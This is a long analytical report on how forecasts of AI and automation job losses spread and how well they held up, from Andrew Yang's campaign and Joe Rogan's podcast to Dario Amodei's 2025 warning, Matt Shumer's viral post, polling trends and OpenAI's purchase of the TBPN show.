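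The cause of the losses was harder to settle. Yang relied on a 2017 Ball State University study that attributed nearly 88% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to rising productivity and about 13% to trade. Michael Hicks, who co-wrote the study, pointed out in NPR's *Do Robots Or Trade Threaten American Workers More?* (2019) that productivity also rises when workers are better educated or firms organise production more efficiently. According to Greenberg's *What's the manufacturing job killer, automation or trade?* (2019), the economist Susan Houseman objected to the study's method itself. For the computer industry, it found five times as many jobs "not filled due to productivity" as the industry had actually lost, a result she called "absurd".

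Other research gave trade a larger role. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and his co-authors found that competition from China accounted for up to 40% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007. A University of Maryland study found that trade with China had reduced employment twice as much as industrial robots had, though it attributed about 1.1 million lost jobs to robots. There was no consensus, and CEPR (2019) complained that an Associated Press fact check had sided with Yang. The two causes are also hard to separate, because software and the internet made it easier to move production abroad. Yang described a real effect of automation, but he was far more confident about its size than the evidence allowed.

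In a nationally televised debate in October 2019, the moderator raised Yang's subject, telling the candidates that about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation in just ten years. She was apparently referring to a Brookings report that had rated a quarter of jobs highly susceptible to automation, meaning that existing technology could automate at least 70% of their tasks. Mark Muro, who co-wrote the report, told NPR that the question had distorted the finding. The moderator had presented a measure of exposure as a forecast of job losses, as people often did with the 47% estimate.

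The trucking forecast was also poorly supported. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, concluded that predictions that millions of jobs would soon be lost were overstated. Forecasters often misread the official job categories and so counted too many truck drivers. Drivers also do work besides driving, which employers would still need someone to do. Both the technology and the regulations limited how fast firms could automate. Long-haul routes would be the easiest to automate, but most drivers work on shorter ones.

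The economist Paul Krugman urged Democrats to stay out of "the robot rabbit hole". He argued that if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been rising quickly. In a passage quoted by The Democratic Strategist, he said it had risen less than half as much between 2007 and 2018 as in the 11 years before. This is a good argument against the claim that a wave of automation was already under way in 2019, but it is little evidence about the effects of later technology. Autor made a similar distinction, warning that automation could matter as much as trade in the long run even if it had mattered less since 2000. Yang's remarks about call centres and accounting have held up better than his figures on factories, since language models can now do much of the work in call centres and accounting.

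### From Sam Harris to Joe Rogan

Few cable news programmes wanted to interview Yang in 2018, so he looked for other people with large audiences. The first was the writer Sam Harris, who released their podcast episode, *Universal Basic Income*, on 18 June 2018. In an interview for Weiss's *Did I Just Get Yanged?*, a New York Times column from January 2020, Yang said that Harris "launched us". He believed the episode had got him invited to speak at a major Democratic fundraiser in Iowa. Harris also introduced him to Joe Rogan, a comedian and martial-arts commentator with one of the most popular podcasts in the country.

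Rogan and Yang talked for nearly two hours on 12 February 2019, mostly about automation and basic income. Yang wrote on his campaign blog that the video had almost a million YouTube views within days. By early 2021 it had more than six million. Online supporters began calling themselves the Yang Gang. 8Asians' *Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang Makes the DNC Debates* quotes a Washington Post report that Yang's Twitter following grew from 40,000 to more than 130,000 in 30 days.

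How much money the interview brought in is less clear. Yang's blog post mentioned "tens of thousands in new donations". A month later the campaign reported raising over $750,000 since about the time of the interview, according to Heavy (2019). By January 2020 Yang remembered "a million bucks in a week". That is hard to reconcile with the campaign's earlier figure, or with its total for January to March 2019, which was under $1.8 million.

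The number of donors mattered more than the sum they gave in qualifying for the first two debates. Candidates needed either 1% in several polls or 65,000 donors, including at least 200 in each of 20 states (Fortune, 2019). Yang passed 65,000 donors in March 2019, and by then a Monmouth poll had put him at 1%. A candidate could therefore get onto national television with a following too small and scattered to win an election anywhere, and a podcast with millions of listeners across the country was a good way to find one.

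His fundraising grew much faster after those June and July debates. The table combines figures from Outside the Beltway's *Outsider Andrew Yang Raises $2.8 Million In Second Quarter*, the Los Angeles Times' *Andrew Yang’s 2020 presidential campaign reports raising $10 million in third quarter* (2019) and HuffPost.

| Quarter of 2019 | Yang | A leading rival |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | Under $1.8 million | Buttigieg, over $7 million |
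| April–June | $2.8 million | Biden, $21.5 million |
| July–September | $10 million | Sanders, $25.3 million |
| October–December | $16.5 million | Buttigieg, $24.7 million |

About 85% of the year's $31 million came in after June, and less than 3% came in the month after the Rogan interview. The podcast probably helped Yang most by getting him into the debates, which brought in far more money than the podcast had. Some of the money was not a response to his argument alone. Nearly a quarter of the third-quarter total came from merchandise, such as hats bearing the word "MATH", according to the Yang campaign's *Behind the Yang2020 Merchandise Success* (2019).

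Yang found donors much more easily than voters. In late September 2019, at the end of his first $10 million fundraising quarter, he had the support of 2% of Democratic voters in a Monmouth poll. The party kept raising its requirements for the debates and now required support in polls as well as donors. For the December debate, candidates needed 200,000 donors and either 4% in four polls or 6% in two polls of early-voting states (Resonate's *Andrew Yang qualifies for December Democratic debate stage* (2019)). Yang was one of only seven who qualified. By the end of the year he had 400,000 donors, only about one American adult in 600, and his average donation was $30.

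### How the idea spread

In *Power in Ideas*, the communication scholars Adams and Kreiss (2021) used Yang's basic income proposal as one of three case studies of how political ideas gain influence. They attributed much of an old idea's success at a particular moment to who presents it, in what form and to which audience. Yang's 2018 book had made the same argument as his podcast interviews but had not created widespread interest. They thought the Rogan interview created that interest and had an "outsized impact" on the spread of basic income and on Yang's main constituency of "young, tech-oriented men".

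Adams and Kreiss drew on interviews with campaign staff, media coverage, Google searches and donation records. Heavy quotes their finding that donations doubled between 12 and 28 February 2019. From 2004 to mid-2020, the searches most closely associated with "universal basic income" contained Yang's name. A senior staff member told them that long interviews suited the campaign because its supporters spent much of their time online and would listen to someone interesting for up to two hours. They also thought it mattered that Rogan interviewed people of very different politics, since listeners could then carry the idea to both left and right. Commentators as far apart as Bill Maher and Tucker Carlson later praised Yang.

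This is good evidence that Rogan helped make Yang known, but weaker evidence of how much the podcast contributed, because Time, CBS and Fox all ran stories about the campaign in the same week. Searches are a poor measure of belief. Someone who looked up Yang's basic income plan may have wanted $1,000 a month, or wanted to know who he was, without accepting that robots had caused the decline of manufacturing.

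Some people changed their minds about the cause of job losses, though nobody knows how many. Russell Peterson, a former Trump voter who had worked at an Olive Garden restaurant, told Weiss that he used to blame immigrants for taking jobs, until he heard Yang blame automation and thought of the self-service checkouts at Walmart. He and his wife moved to Vermont to volunteer for the campaign in neighbouring New Hampshire.

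*Automation and Support for a Universal Basic Income* (Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski, 2025) used Pew survey data and found that Americans who were more aware of automation were also more anxious about it and more likely to favour a basic income. The link between awareness and anxiety was stronger among people with lower incomes and less education. Yang would have hoped for this pattern, but it may arise because people who already favour a basic income pay more attention to news about automation. Menon and Zhang's experiment randomly assigned people to read a warning, and the warning did not increase support for a basic income.

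### Whether podcasts change how people vote

People choose their podcasts, so comparing Rogan's listeners with everyone else cannot show whether he influences them. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the places and dates of Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) events as something like a natural experiment. Rogan has long been the lead commentator for the UFC, which stages mixed martial arts events around the United States. When an event comes to town, more local people look him up and listen to his podcast.

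The researchers first measured who listens, using a panel of people who let a research company track their online viewing and listening. Men accounted for 83.4% of the time spent on Rogan's podcast, and for 88.5% among people aged 28 or under. His audience is older than its reputation suggests, with a median age of 35, and men aged 19 to 28 made up only about 15% of the total time. But his podcast reached more young men than any other political or news channel online. The panel data start in 2022 or 2023, so his audience during Yang's campaign may have been different.

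For the voting results, Ash and colleagues used official records of who voted in Republican and Democratic primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates, from 2000 to 2024. They compared counties that had hosted a UFC event in the previous two years with counties that had not, and tested whether men aged 19 to 28 had moved towards one party more than young women and older people had. Suppose that after an event the Republican share of primary voters rises, relative to counties without a recent event, by five percentage points among young men, two among young women, two among older men and one among older women. The gap between the sexes has grown by three points among the young and by one among older people, so the estimated effect is two points.

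Over all elections, the events did not move young men towards either party by a statistically significant amount (the estimate was −0.8 points). Ash and colleagues also had a language model classify transcripts of Rogan's podcast, and found that he mostly spoke favourably of Bernie Sanders in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns and of Trump in the 2024 one. UFC events moved young men in the same directions, by about 1.5 points towards the Democrats in the 2016 and 2020 presidential primaries and about 2.5 points towards the Republicans in 2024.

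There was no such effect after boxing matches or NASCAR races, or in primaries held in the same years without Sanders or Trump on the ballot. These checks make it unlikely that sporting events in general, or existing local trends, produced the result. They are weaker evidence against the UFC itself as a cause in 2024, because Trump often attends its events, and fans who came to like him there would also have voted differently only when he was on the ballot. Ash and colleagues answer that the UFC's ties to Trump cannot explain a shift towards the Democrats in the earlier primaries. That is a fair reply, but it means their argument depends mostly on the smaller of the two effects.

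Another possibility is that the events made young men more interested in politics, and they then voted in whichever primary was competitive. In 2020 that was the Democratic primary, since Trump had no serious challenger, and in 2024 it was the Republican primary, since Joe Biden had none. This would not explain 2016, when both primaries were competitive.

The increase in listening also looks small for such a large effect. In the 150 days after an event, the share of young men who watched or listened to Rogan on a given day rose by about half a percentage point relative to other groups, or less than one extra day of listening per young man. Either the panel missed much of what people listened to, Rogan was remarkably persuasive, or the events also influenced votes in other ways.

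Even if the podcast caused the whole effect, that would not show what listeners believed about AI. The records show which party's primary a person voted in, but not which candidate they chose or why. Ash and colleagues did not measure how often Rogan talked about automation or whether his listeners expected to lose their jobs. Their results suggest that some young men changed political sides along with a host they liked. Yang was a guest for two hours, and listeners could have enjoyed the conversation without adopting his view of automation or voting for him.

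### After the campaign

Yang outlasted more than a dozen rivals, including three senators and two governors, but did badly once voting began. He won about 3% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary in February 2020, withdrew that night and finished with no delegates.

Congress did not adopt his basic income, but a month later it approved one-off payments of up to $1,200 to most adults because of the pandemic. Adams and Kreiss write that COVID-19 brought the idea "even closer to the center of policy debates". Americans' Google searches for basic income rose modestly during Yang's campaign and much more in March 2020, then fell back but stayed above their earlier level. Yang had made the idea familiar, which may have helped when the emergency came, but the payments were a response to lockdowns, not to automation. He later founded Humanity Forward, a non-profit that continued to promote his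 ideas.

Little evidence suggests that Yang left the public more worried about automation. In the survey he cited in 2018, 70% expected job losses, and Pew found similar shares in 2024 (64%) and 2026 (71%), although the questions differed. Few American graduates told Gallup in 2021 that they feared for their own jobs, even though he had spent two years warning that accountants and insurance staff were at risk.

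In 2019 Yang told Fortune that as many as a third of workers could face unemployment in the near future. The labour market has not borne this out so far, but interest in his warning has revived. In 2026 the podcast Giant Ideas suggested that he "might have been onto something", citing Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs, which is also a forecast.

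## Dario Amodei's warning of May 2025 and what followed

Amodei made that forecast in an interview Axios published on 28 May 2025. Yang had warned about automation as a candidate for office, whereas Amodei ran a company that was building and selling the technology. His position gave the warning authority but also gave people a reason to distrust it.

### What Amodei told Axios

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment up to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was then about 4%, or roughly 7 million people. A rate of 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and 20% about 27 million more. Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would add 27 million unemployed only if there were 54 million such jobs, a third of US employment, and nobody who lost one found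 other work. The top of Amodei's range therefore makes sense only if AI also eliminates many jobs that are above entry level or not white-collar.

News outlets disagreed about whom Amodei meant when he said, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen". The Daily Beast took "them" to mean Americans in general, and The Post Millennial took it to mean both lawmakers and Americans. In the original article, the quotation follows three remarks by the journalists: that lawmakers don't understand the threat or don't believe in it, that chief executives are afraid to talk about it, and that many workers won't realise the risk until it hits them. "Them" most naturally refers to the workers, who are mentioned last. But the journalists chose where to put the quotation and did not print the question he was answering. The next day, Amodei settled the larger question of whom he considered unaware.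 He told CNN that neither "the broader public" nor legislators were fully aware of what was going on, according to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*.

Amodei said he wanted to shock the government and other AI companies into preparing. He wanted them to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect of mass job losses, and said that AI producers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Duffy reports in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning* that Amodei told CNN he was speaking up because other AI leaders had not done so as much.

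Axios also described how Amodei and others expected the losses to happen. AI companies keep improving their models until the models match people at more and more tasks. The government says little, because it fears falling behind China or alarming workers, and most Americans pay little attention. Then, almost overnight, employers see how much they could save. They stop creating posts, leave vacancies unfilled, and finally replace staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own, and the public notices too late. The fall in hiring of young Americans that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found resembles the early part of this sequence, but it has been gradual, and there has been no sign of the sudden replacement that Amodei and others expected.

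Amodei's first remedy was to warn people. Anthropic had already set up an index of how different occupations used its Claude models, and a council of economic advisers. The article also suggested teaching workers to use AI, briefing members of Congress, retraining, and redistributing some of the AI companies' wealth. Amodei himself proposed a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected. At 3%, raising $1 trillion a year would take about $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly the annual output of the US economy, so the tax would pay for little until the industry was many times larger.

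### Television, podcasts and other chief executives

The warning spread quickly. The same day, MSNBC discussed it for eight minutes with Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, who had interviewed Amodei with a colleague (*A 'white-collar bloodbath'*, 2025). CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei the next day. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), who had never heard of Amodei until that week, called his warning the most important message for that year's graduates.

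Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, discussed the warning on his podcast *War Room* the day it appeared. He said "we have to get ahead of this" or there would be mass unemployment, particularly among people under 30 in entry-level jobs. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) described the warning as spreading through pro-Trump media, but Axios had interviewed Bannon for the original article, so he was not simply reacting to the news. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk expected job displacement to be a top issue in the 2028 election. He wrote that people who worked with their hands would probably be spared, while office workers, who increasingly voted Democratic, would be the first victims.

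Bannon believed Amodei's warning but did not trust the AI industry. In November 2025 he mocked the "boy geniuses" of AI and said he "wouldn't trust these people to do anything", according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector*.

Other chief executives made similar predictions that summer. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir warned of "deep societal upheavals" that many in the elite were ignoring (Ma, 2025, *AI could unleash 'deep societal upheavals' that many elites are ignoring*). Jim Farley of Ford said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." By July, executives were no longer dodging the question, according to Cutter and Zimmerman (2025, *CEOs Start Saying Quiet Part Out Loud*).

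VandeHei wrote in Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) that Farley had said almost the same thing as Amodei. Farley's claim was much larger, because it covered all office workers and not just those in entry-level jobs. Andy Jassy of Amazon made a narrower claim in June, saying he expected AI to reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. His claim was better grounded, because he had a large say in whether that would happen. Six weeks later he sounded more cheerful, telling investors that AI would make his employees' jobs "more enjoyable" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*).

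Amodei was not the first to speak, though he may have made it easier for others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Joe Rogan in January 2025 that AI would probably do the work of a mid-level engineer that year. Officials in Washington were less receptive. In September, VandeHei complained that the White House and Congress seemed more interested in beating China than in preparing workers, and that top officials dismissed predictions of mass job loss as "doomerism".

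### Whether the warning had evidence behind it

Critics objected within two days that Amodei had cited no research for the 50% figure. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) also questioned a scenario he had described to Axios, in which the economy grows by 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. The labour economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN that output per worker would have to jump by about 30% for this to happen, compared with the 2–3% it grew when offices adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

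Sojourner's figure is right if unemployment reaches 20% within one year. Output would be 10% higher, and the share of the workforce with a job would fall from about 96% to 80%, so each remaining worker would have to produce 32% more. If unemployment took five years to reach 20%, output per worker would have to grow by about 14% a year, which is still several times faster than in the computer era.

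Amodei told CNN that about 60% of people used Anthropic's models to help with their work and 40% to automate it, and that the automated share was growing. These figures describe how people use Claude, but they don't show how many employers have cut jobs as a result, or how many will.

Many critics argued from history. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban pointed out that the United States had once had more than two million secretaries, and expected new companies to increase total employment again. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, wrote in an email to CNN that this kind of argument was true of the past, but that intelligent machines would be able to do the new jobs too, and would probably learn them faster than people. Earlier machines left people with work that only people could do. The two sides disagree mainly about how much such work AI will leave, which nobody yet knows.

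### The charge of self-interest

The same CNN article called Amodei a salesman and his warnings "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement). Anthropic had released a new version of Claude days earlier, and Amodei had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting its abilities. An employer who hears that AI can replace half of all junior staff may well want to buy it. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026).

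Some critics suspected other motives. The futurist Tracey Follows told CNN that if unemployment did reach 20%, Anthropic could escape blame by saying it had warned everyone. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it". According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. After Amodei repeated his case for regulation on the television programme *60 Minutes* in November, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objected that Anthropic could afford the kind of regulation he wanted.

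Amodei's best defence was that he had proposed taxing his own industry, which he said was "definitely not in my economic interest". That counts against the idea that the warning was purely an advertisement. But a tax on every AI company would not disadvantage Anthropic against its American rivals, and Anthropic loses nothing by proposing one while Congress shows no sign of passing it.

Huang had a financial interest in the opposite message, since Nvidia earns more when companies and governments feel comfortable buying AI. According to Fortune (2026), in May 2026 he called the 50% claim "ridiculous", blamed such talk on chief executives with a "God complex", and estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs. Both men profit from AI, so examining their motives cannot settle whether the forecast is right. Motives matter more when a speaker offers no evidence, because listeners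 have only the speaker's word to rely on.

Whether AI companies have a duty to speak is a separate question. If Amodei believed his forecast, keeping quiet would have left people less prepared. He told Axios that workers were "already a little bit better off" if the company managed to warn them. But a duty to be honest would also require him to explain where the 50% came from and how sure he was of it.

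In *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, Romero (2025) answered "Then stop" to people who build a technology and warn that it will take others' jobs. Amodei told CNN that he didn't think anyone could "stop this bus" and hoped only to steer it a little. Axios added that China would keep going even if American companies slowed down. That may be a good reason for one company to continue, but all its competitors could give the same reason.

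### Matt Shumer's post

The second wave began on 10 February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs the small AI company that makes the writing assistant HyperWrite, posted a long essay on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had yet noticed the coronavirus, and wrote that AI would be "much, much bigger than Covid". In an abridged version, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) said he no longer did the technical work of his job, and that he would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished software. He thought the same change would reach lawyers, accountants, doctors and others within one to five years.

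Shumer cited Amodei but made him sound more certain. Amodei had told Axios that AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but Shumer wrote that Amodei had predicted it *would*. Amodei wanted governments to prepare, while Shumer told individuals to buy a $20-a-month AI subscription, practise for an hour a day, save money and be careful about debt.

X's counter showed 73 million views within two days, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) called such counts "not-always-reliable". Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow* later put the figure at more than 75 million, with over 100,000 likes, or about one like for every 750 views. A view means little more than the post appearing on a screen, so the number of people who read its several thousand words must be far smaller.

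Critics of Shumer's post repeated what others had said about Amodei. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer gave no data on how reliable the latest models were (Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*). Shumer's evidence was mostly his own experience with software. A programmer can run code and see at once whether it works, but a mistake in a contract may go unnoticed for years.

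A Daily Wire writer mocked Shumer for selling AI tools while telling people that the only way out was to pay for AI tools. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that the columnist Megan McArdle defended him. She argued that if the AI-generated "word salad" critics complained about could persuade so many people, that was itself a reason to expect AI to be disruptive. Her argument may hold for people who write persuasive essays for a living, but it gives little reason to expect disruption in jobs such as accounting.

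Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, worried about the political effects. They noted that Shumer had since said he did not mean to scare anyone, but thought a comparison with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to scare people. Legislators were already under pressure to restrict AI because so many people feared it. Chilson and Frazier wanted Congress to pass a tax credit for training workers in AI rather than restrictions. Both work for the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation.

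### How members of Congress answered

Fox Business asked two members of Congress about the post. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, agreed that many workers would lose their jobs and need retraining, and that some would need a safety net. But he said history showed it was "absolutely not true" that there would be fewer jobs overall. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, feared that millions of people would come back from lunch to find their jobs gone, and said the time to prepare was now.

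Both of them knew about the risk, although Amodei had said legislators were unaware of it. Like economists, they disagreed about whether the job losses would last. Obernolte had co-chaired a House task force that recommended retraining in December 2024, but little of its 250-page report had become law.

Other members of Congress raised AI's effect on jobs in the following weeks. Bernie Sanders, who has also cited Amodei's forecast in his own report, gave a Senate speech on AI and robotics on 25 February (Congressional Record, 2026). On 6 March, a bipartisan group of senators asked federal agencies for better data on how AI affects workers (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact*, 2026).

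The subject was already on the agenda before Shumer's post. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Rep. Liccardo's office published on 9 February, the day before the post, describes Americans as "understandably anxious" about AI and politicians as eager to calm them before the midterm elections. It also mentions that Sanders had already called for a halt to building data centres. Shumer's post gave journalists a reason to ask members of Congress about AI and jobs, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's position.

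### What Amodei and his head of economics said in 2026

Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported that he again gave a period of one to five years. The five years end in May 2030 if counted from the Axios interview, or in January 2031 if counted from the essay. If the period restarted each time someone repeated the forecast, no outcome could prove it wrong, so it is fairest to hold him to the original deadline of May 2030.

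In May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an event with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, the other 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, linked this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

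Whether people keep their jobs then depends on demand. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours and AI takes over nine of them. Each lawyer can now handle ten times as many contracts. If clients order ten times as many, every lawyer is still needed, but if they order only three times as many, seven in ten lawyers are not. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause "big disruption". Even if demand eventually grew tenfold, many lawyers could lose their jobs before it did.

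Lichtenberg thought Amodei had either changed his mind or found it useful to sound optimistic while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing possible regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) reports that Business Insider pointed to AI companies' planned stock-market listings. Yet in June Amodei published a policy essay arguing that large and lasting job losses were still quite likely and might be an intrinsic property of the technology, which makes it unlikely that he was only trying to reassure investors. The essay proposed better statistics, wage insurance for workers forced into worse-paid jobs, and tax breaks for firms that kept their staff. If demand for human labour fell permanently, he also wanted a universal basic income funded by taxes on companies and capital gains.

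A month later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen more among workers whose jobs included many tasks that people automate with Claude. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, described McCrory's assessment as sharply at odds with Amodei's warnings.

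McCrory attributed this to the unevenness of AI's abilities. No occupation in the O*NET database consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. People with more expertise also get better results from it, which makes AI more of an aid to skilled workers than a substitute for them. Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, likewise expects AI to replace some tasks but create others, and concludes that the "white-collar bloodbath" will not happen.

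The explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because an employer can cut staff without automating a whole occupation. Unemployment by occupation is also a poor measure of entry-level losses, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. McCrory did acknowledge that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had softened.

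The two men can both be right, since McCrory was forecasting the year to July 2027 and Amodei the period up to 2030. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, 18 months after the interview and far below 10%, so the evidence so far counts against the earliest part of Amodei's range. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios for the US labour market, with different levels of disruption, that Anthropic published in September. Scenarios make it easier to see what a forecast assumes, which was hard to do in May 2025. The older warning is still circulating, though, and *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported a five-year timeline in late November 2026.

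### Whether the headlines made people more afraid

Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* reported Pew's finding that more Americans now expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It added that predictions of a job-loss "bloodbath" and alarming headlines, the most famous of which Axios had published, were "clearly influencing" the mood, but gave no evidence for this.

The dates of the polls offer a rough test.

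| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Neither |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 52%, August 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | Amodei's and Shumer's |
| Pew: AI will mean fewer US jobs | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | Amodei's and Shumer's |
| Gallup: worried that technology will make own job obsolete | About 22%, 2023 | 20%, August 2025 | Amodei's |
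| Gallup: worried that technology will make own job obsolete | 20%, August 2025 | 27%, August 2026 | Shumer's |

General concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and was no higher after both warnings. The warnings came too late to have contributed to that rise, though other headlines may have. Three months after Amodei's interview, workers were no more worried about their own jobs than they had been in 2023. Gallup surveys only about 500 workers each time, so it could have missed an increase of a few points, but it would probably have detected a large, immediate effect.

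The increases in expected job losses and in workers' fears fit the claim. However, Pew's two surveys were 22 months apart, and opinion could have changed in the nine months between the first survey and Amodei's warning. The year in which workers' fears rose included Shumer's post, but also a wave of layoff announcements in autumn 2025, weak hiring, and a large increase in the number of people using AI at work. Colvin (2025) observed that it had become acceptable, even virtuous, for chief executives to talk about replacing people with AI. In a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Some of them may be wrong about the cause, but a friend's layoff probably makes a stronger impression on people than a headline does.

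Differences between age groups don't settle the matter either. Expectations of job losses rose by 12 points among adults under 30 and by five among those aged 65 and over, although older people watch far more cable news. Young people may have been responding to a poor job market, or they may have seen the warnings online and taken them more seriously because the warnings were about entry-level jobs.

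A rise in concern after a warning shows only that the warning could have contributed. Fear can also increase coverage, because editors publish more stories on subjects that already worry their readers. To isolate the effect of the Axios interview, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in the weeks just before and after 28 May 2025, ideally of people who had seen the coverage and similar people who had not. The experiments suggest that the effect would have been small. The forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment raised concern only slightly, and the effects of the speeches in the three-country study had disappeared two months later. But those participants read a single text, while Americans heard Amodei's forecast repeatedly for 18 months, and no experiment has tested the effect of such repetition.

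Even if headlines raised public concern, the concern could still be justified, because people also learn about real dangers from the news.

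## OpenAI's purchase of a talk show, and who listens to technology podcasts

Amodei and Shumer relied on journalists and social media to spread their warnings. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought its own show, TBPN, which covers technology and business and streams live for three hours every weekday. Its audience is tiny next to that of a popular podcast, but many of its viewers found, finance or run technology companies. Those viewers could affect what happens to jobs even if most of the public never hears of the show.

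### What OpenAI bought

Two technology entrepreneurs, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, started the show in October 2024 and began streaming it daily in March 2025. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes the show as a mix of industry gossip, friendly interviews with executives and celebrations of funding rounds, for which the hosts bang a giant gong. Their guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

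Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, explained the purchase in a message to staff that OpenAI (2026) published. She wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us", because a company driving such a large change had a responsibility to help create a "constructive conversation" about it. She also wanted the hosts to help with OpenAI's marketing outside the show.

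An NBC News poll in March had found that most American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and Altman had admitted misjudging how much people distrusted it. But if OpenAI wanted to reassure the public, TBPN was an odd choice, since most of its viewers already liked technology. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told NPR that OpenAI seemed to be trying to control the conversation among insiders (republished by Michigan Public). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said he hoped to bring the show's ideas to "bigger and bigger audiences" (Gold and Stelter, *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast*).

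OpenAI did not disclose the price. One source told the Financial Times it was in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026)), while the Television Academy gives a reported range of $100–125 million. TBPN earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025, so even $100 million would be 20 times that amount, or about $1,400 for each viewer of an average episode.

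TBPN expected more than $30 million in revenue in 2026, but its advertising business was to close after the sale, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, so OpenAI must have wanted the show for reasons other than the growth of its business. Even $300 million would have been about 0.25% of the $122 billion in funding that OpenAI announced that week, so the company could easily afford the purchase.

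### The promise of independence

OpenAI promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and Lehane said the contract guaranteed this. But TBPN became part of OpenAI's strategy department and reports to Lehane, who is responsible for the company's public messaging.

The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that these arrangements contradict each other. It said the show cannot be independent, however much freedom it has at first, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff. An owner can also influence coverage without giving orders. Hosts who know who pays them may ask gentler questions or avoid a subject, and viewers cannot notice a story that nobody covered.

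Coogan answered the objection on air. "We can say whatever we want because we're live", he told viewers, adding that the hosts did not need to clear anything with anyone. Altman wrote that he didn't expect them to go any easier on OpenAI. Broadcasting live does prevent the company from cutting an awkward remark before viewers hear it, but the hosts could still hold back. Coogan had also known Altman for about 13 years, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company. In OpenAI's announcement, Hays described the sale as "moving from commentary to real impact" on how people understand the technology, which sounds more like a communications team's job than a critic's.

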